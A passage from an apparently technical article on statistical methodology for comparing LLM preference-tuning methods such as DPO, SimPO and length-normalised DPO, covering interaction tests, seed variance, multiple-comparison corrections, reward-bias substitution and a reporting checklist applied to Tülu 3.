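A reversal requires each method to be truly ahead on one subset, and a significant interaction doesn't establish that. Each lead here has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the leads of 3 and 4 points could both be due to chance.

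Because all four models answer the same questions, we can make the test more sensitive by calculating the interaction for each question and taking the standard error of the mean of those 805 values. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, so subtracting the scores cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. If results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5 between models, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, falling from 3.1 to 2.2, and the threshold falls to 4.3 points. Length-controlled win rates come from a regression over all the questions, so the simplest method for them is to resample the questions many times and recompute all four rates each time.

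Different seeds also add error. The table shows the interaction needed if a model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across retraining runs.

| Training runs per method and subset | Independent scores | Same questions, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed variation ignored | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

Moving from one run to three helps much more than moving from three to five. With so few runs, the estimate of seed variation is uncertain, so these thresholds are slightly too low. Seed variation can also depend heavily on the model. When SFT was repeated with different seeds for Tülu 3, average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 70.0 to 72.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. If the dataset is large enough, drawing a new sample of pairs for each seed also captures chance differences between the subsets.

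A true interaction exactly at the threshold would be detected only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the interaction must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 6 points even with shared questions and no seed variation. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction would require about 3,300 questions.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If method B scores 10% and method A scores 15% on one dataset, and they score 40% and 48% on another, A's lead is larger on the second dataset in percentage points but larger on the first as an odds ratio. Reversals don't have this problem, because the same method leads on a given dataset whatever the scale.

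### A real reversal that passes the test

After releasing *SimPO*, Meng and colleagues added an experiment applying length normalisation to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for their two Mistral settings.

| | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Length normalisation raises the score by 5.9 points in one setting and lowers it by 5.1 in the other. The difference between these effects is 11.0 points, or 3.8 standard errors if the scores are independent, and each effect is itself more than two standard errors from zero. Few published reversals are this clear. If variation between seeds added a standard deviation of 1.5 points to each score, the difference would still be 2.7 standard errors, but the effect in the Instruct setting would drop to 1.7. On Arena-Hard, length normalisation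 raises the score by 4.8 points in one setting and lowers it by only 0.7 in the other.

Meng and colleagues attribute the gain in the Base setting to a strong length bias in its preference data. That explanation fits the way DPO's loss works, but the two settings differ in more than length. Meng and colleagues report a significant gain only with Mistral Base, even though Llama 3's Base model was trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, so the length gap alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The design above could test the length explanation directly by training one Mistral model on two subsets that differ only in length gap.

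### Correct for the number of comparisons

Nine methods make 36 pairs. Even if the data had no effect on how the methods in any pair compare, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce 1.8 false interactions on average. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so an interaction counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0014. This raises the threshold from 2 standard errors to about 3.2, which is 6.9 points with shared questions and no seed variation.

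Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest were 0.0005, 0.0016 and 0.0100, only the first would be significant, because 0.0016 is above 0.05/35.

Making fewer comparisons is often better than correcting for many. Comparing each of the other eight methods only with DPO takes eight tests and lowers the threshold to about 2.7 standard errors. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction. Extra benchmarks count as extra tests unless researchers choose one main benchmark beforehand.

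### Check what the trained models do

Balancing a dataset on length doesn't guarantee that the trained models differ only in ways related to length. Max Lamparth and colleagues study a similar problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They tested each penalty with four seeds.

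| Penalty | Mean length, tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, without lowering accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU questions. But on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers to factual questions, it became less accurate and more confident. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to the original model's, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change.

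Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. The harm is well supported, but this explanation is less certain. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of which came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence, and they didn't test whether the reward model favoured confident answers in this run. The 95% interval for accuracy under the largest penalty is 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy and one reward model.

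They also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't establish that a correction worked, even if the true quality of every response is known. In the proof, each response has a length, a second unwanted feature and a true quality. The reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. If the features have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ across the starting model's responses and weights $c$ in the reward, training moves their averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$. The correction therefore changes average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{13}$ is the covariance between length and quality. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and features with a variance of 1.

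| Length's correlation with the second feature / quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 / −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 / 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 / 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the starting model. The fixed test set and the two rewards are the same, so every score computed from them is identical. The definition of substitution is broad because it includes any change in the second feature, and here that unwanted feature decreases. According to a companion result, the remedy is to measure both quality and the other features on responses from the models trained with and without the correction.

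None of the 30 published works in the survey reports enough to establish success in this sense. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of those the evidence comes from Lamparth's own tests. Another twelve report better outputs but don't track enough side effects. The remaining thirteen, including SimPO and SamPO, don't isolate or measure the effect on quality. This evidence is too incomplete to conclude that most corrections fail.

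### From reward corrections to balanced datasets

Trained models still need to be tested when the dataset has been balanced. The companion result requires only the two trained policies, so it applies whether the reward, the loss or the data changed. A length gap of zero describes the dataset's responses, and the trained model may write quite different ones. Averages can also mislead. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that cut the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, where the reward model chooses between responses, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

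The algebra for subtracting length from a reward doesn't apply to removing pairs from a dataset, because subtraction leaves the reward's other terms unchanged, while removing pairs can change everything the model learns. Lamparth and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to changes in the data, but they don't give a separate proof.

Results from balanced and reweighted datasets suggest caution in correcting preference data for length. One survey describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which balancing the pairs by length lowered a reward model's accuracy on the WebGPT dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Some of that loss may be harmless, since length helps predict labels from people who like long answers. But when Bu and colleagues trained a policy with a length-balanced reward model, it won 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 45%.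 Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. In another study, reweighting pairs lowered a reward model's score on one safety test by 44 points. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

Balancing used as a correction is meant to improve the model, but in a comparison of algorithms it is meant to test whether the gap between two methods changes. If balancing makes DPO and SimPO equally overconfident, their ranking may not change. If it makes only DPO overconfident, the length gap may still have caused the change in ranking, but through its effect on confidence. Measuring answer length, stated confidence, sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) and factual accuracy for all four trained models would distinguish these cases.

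### A reporting checklist, applied to Tülu 3

The left column lists what a comparison should report. The right column applies each item to the experiment that led the Tülu 3 developers to choose length-normalised DPO.

| What to report | *Tulu 3*'s comparison of losses |
|---|---|
| The claim and the data it covers | A choice of loss for one training recipe, tested on UltraFeedback |
| Length gaps, source models, score margins and label quality | Not given alongside the results |
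| Starting models | The same early SFT checkpoint throughout |
| Settings tried for each method | Length-normalised DPO 6, SimPO 2, PPO 2, DPO 1 |
| Amount of training and batch size | Differ between methods |
| Separate prompts for tuning and final scores | One average score serves both purposes |
| Seeds and error estimates | One score per setting, with no error estimate |
| Interaction between method and dataset | Impossible to test with one dataset |
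| Number of comparisons and any correction | 11 runs shown, no correction |
| Behaviour of the trained models | An average score only |

The best length-normalised DPO run scored 57.3, ahead of the best PPO run (55.5), the only standard DPO run (55.2) and the best SimPO run (52.9). The SFT checkpoint scored 55.7, so only length-normalised DPO improved on it. But the six length-normalised runs ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. Three beat the standard DPO run, one tied with it and two scored lower.

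The winning run also trained for one epoch, while standard DPO trained for three. With the same learning rate and $\beta$ but three epochs, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4, below standard DPO. Training for one epoch instead of three therefore raised its score by 3.9 points, nearly twice the winner's 2.1-point lead over standard DPO. Standard DPO might have gained just as much from shorter training.

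The experiment gave the developers a loss that worked for their model, which was all they needed, but it doesn't show that length normalisation beats standard DPO, even on UltraFeedback. Five more DPO runs, including some with one epoch, would have given both losses the same number of settings. Each run took about four hours on one machine, so all five would have used less than half the compute of a single PPO run. Djuhera and colleagues later followed the Tülu 3 recommendation and used the same loss for all five datasets in their study, although it had been chosen on one.
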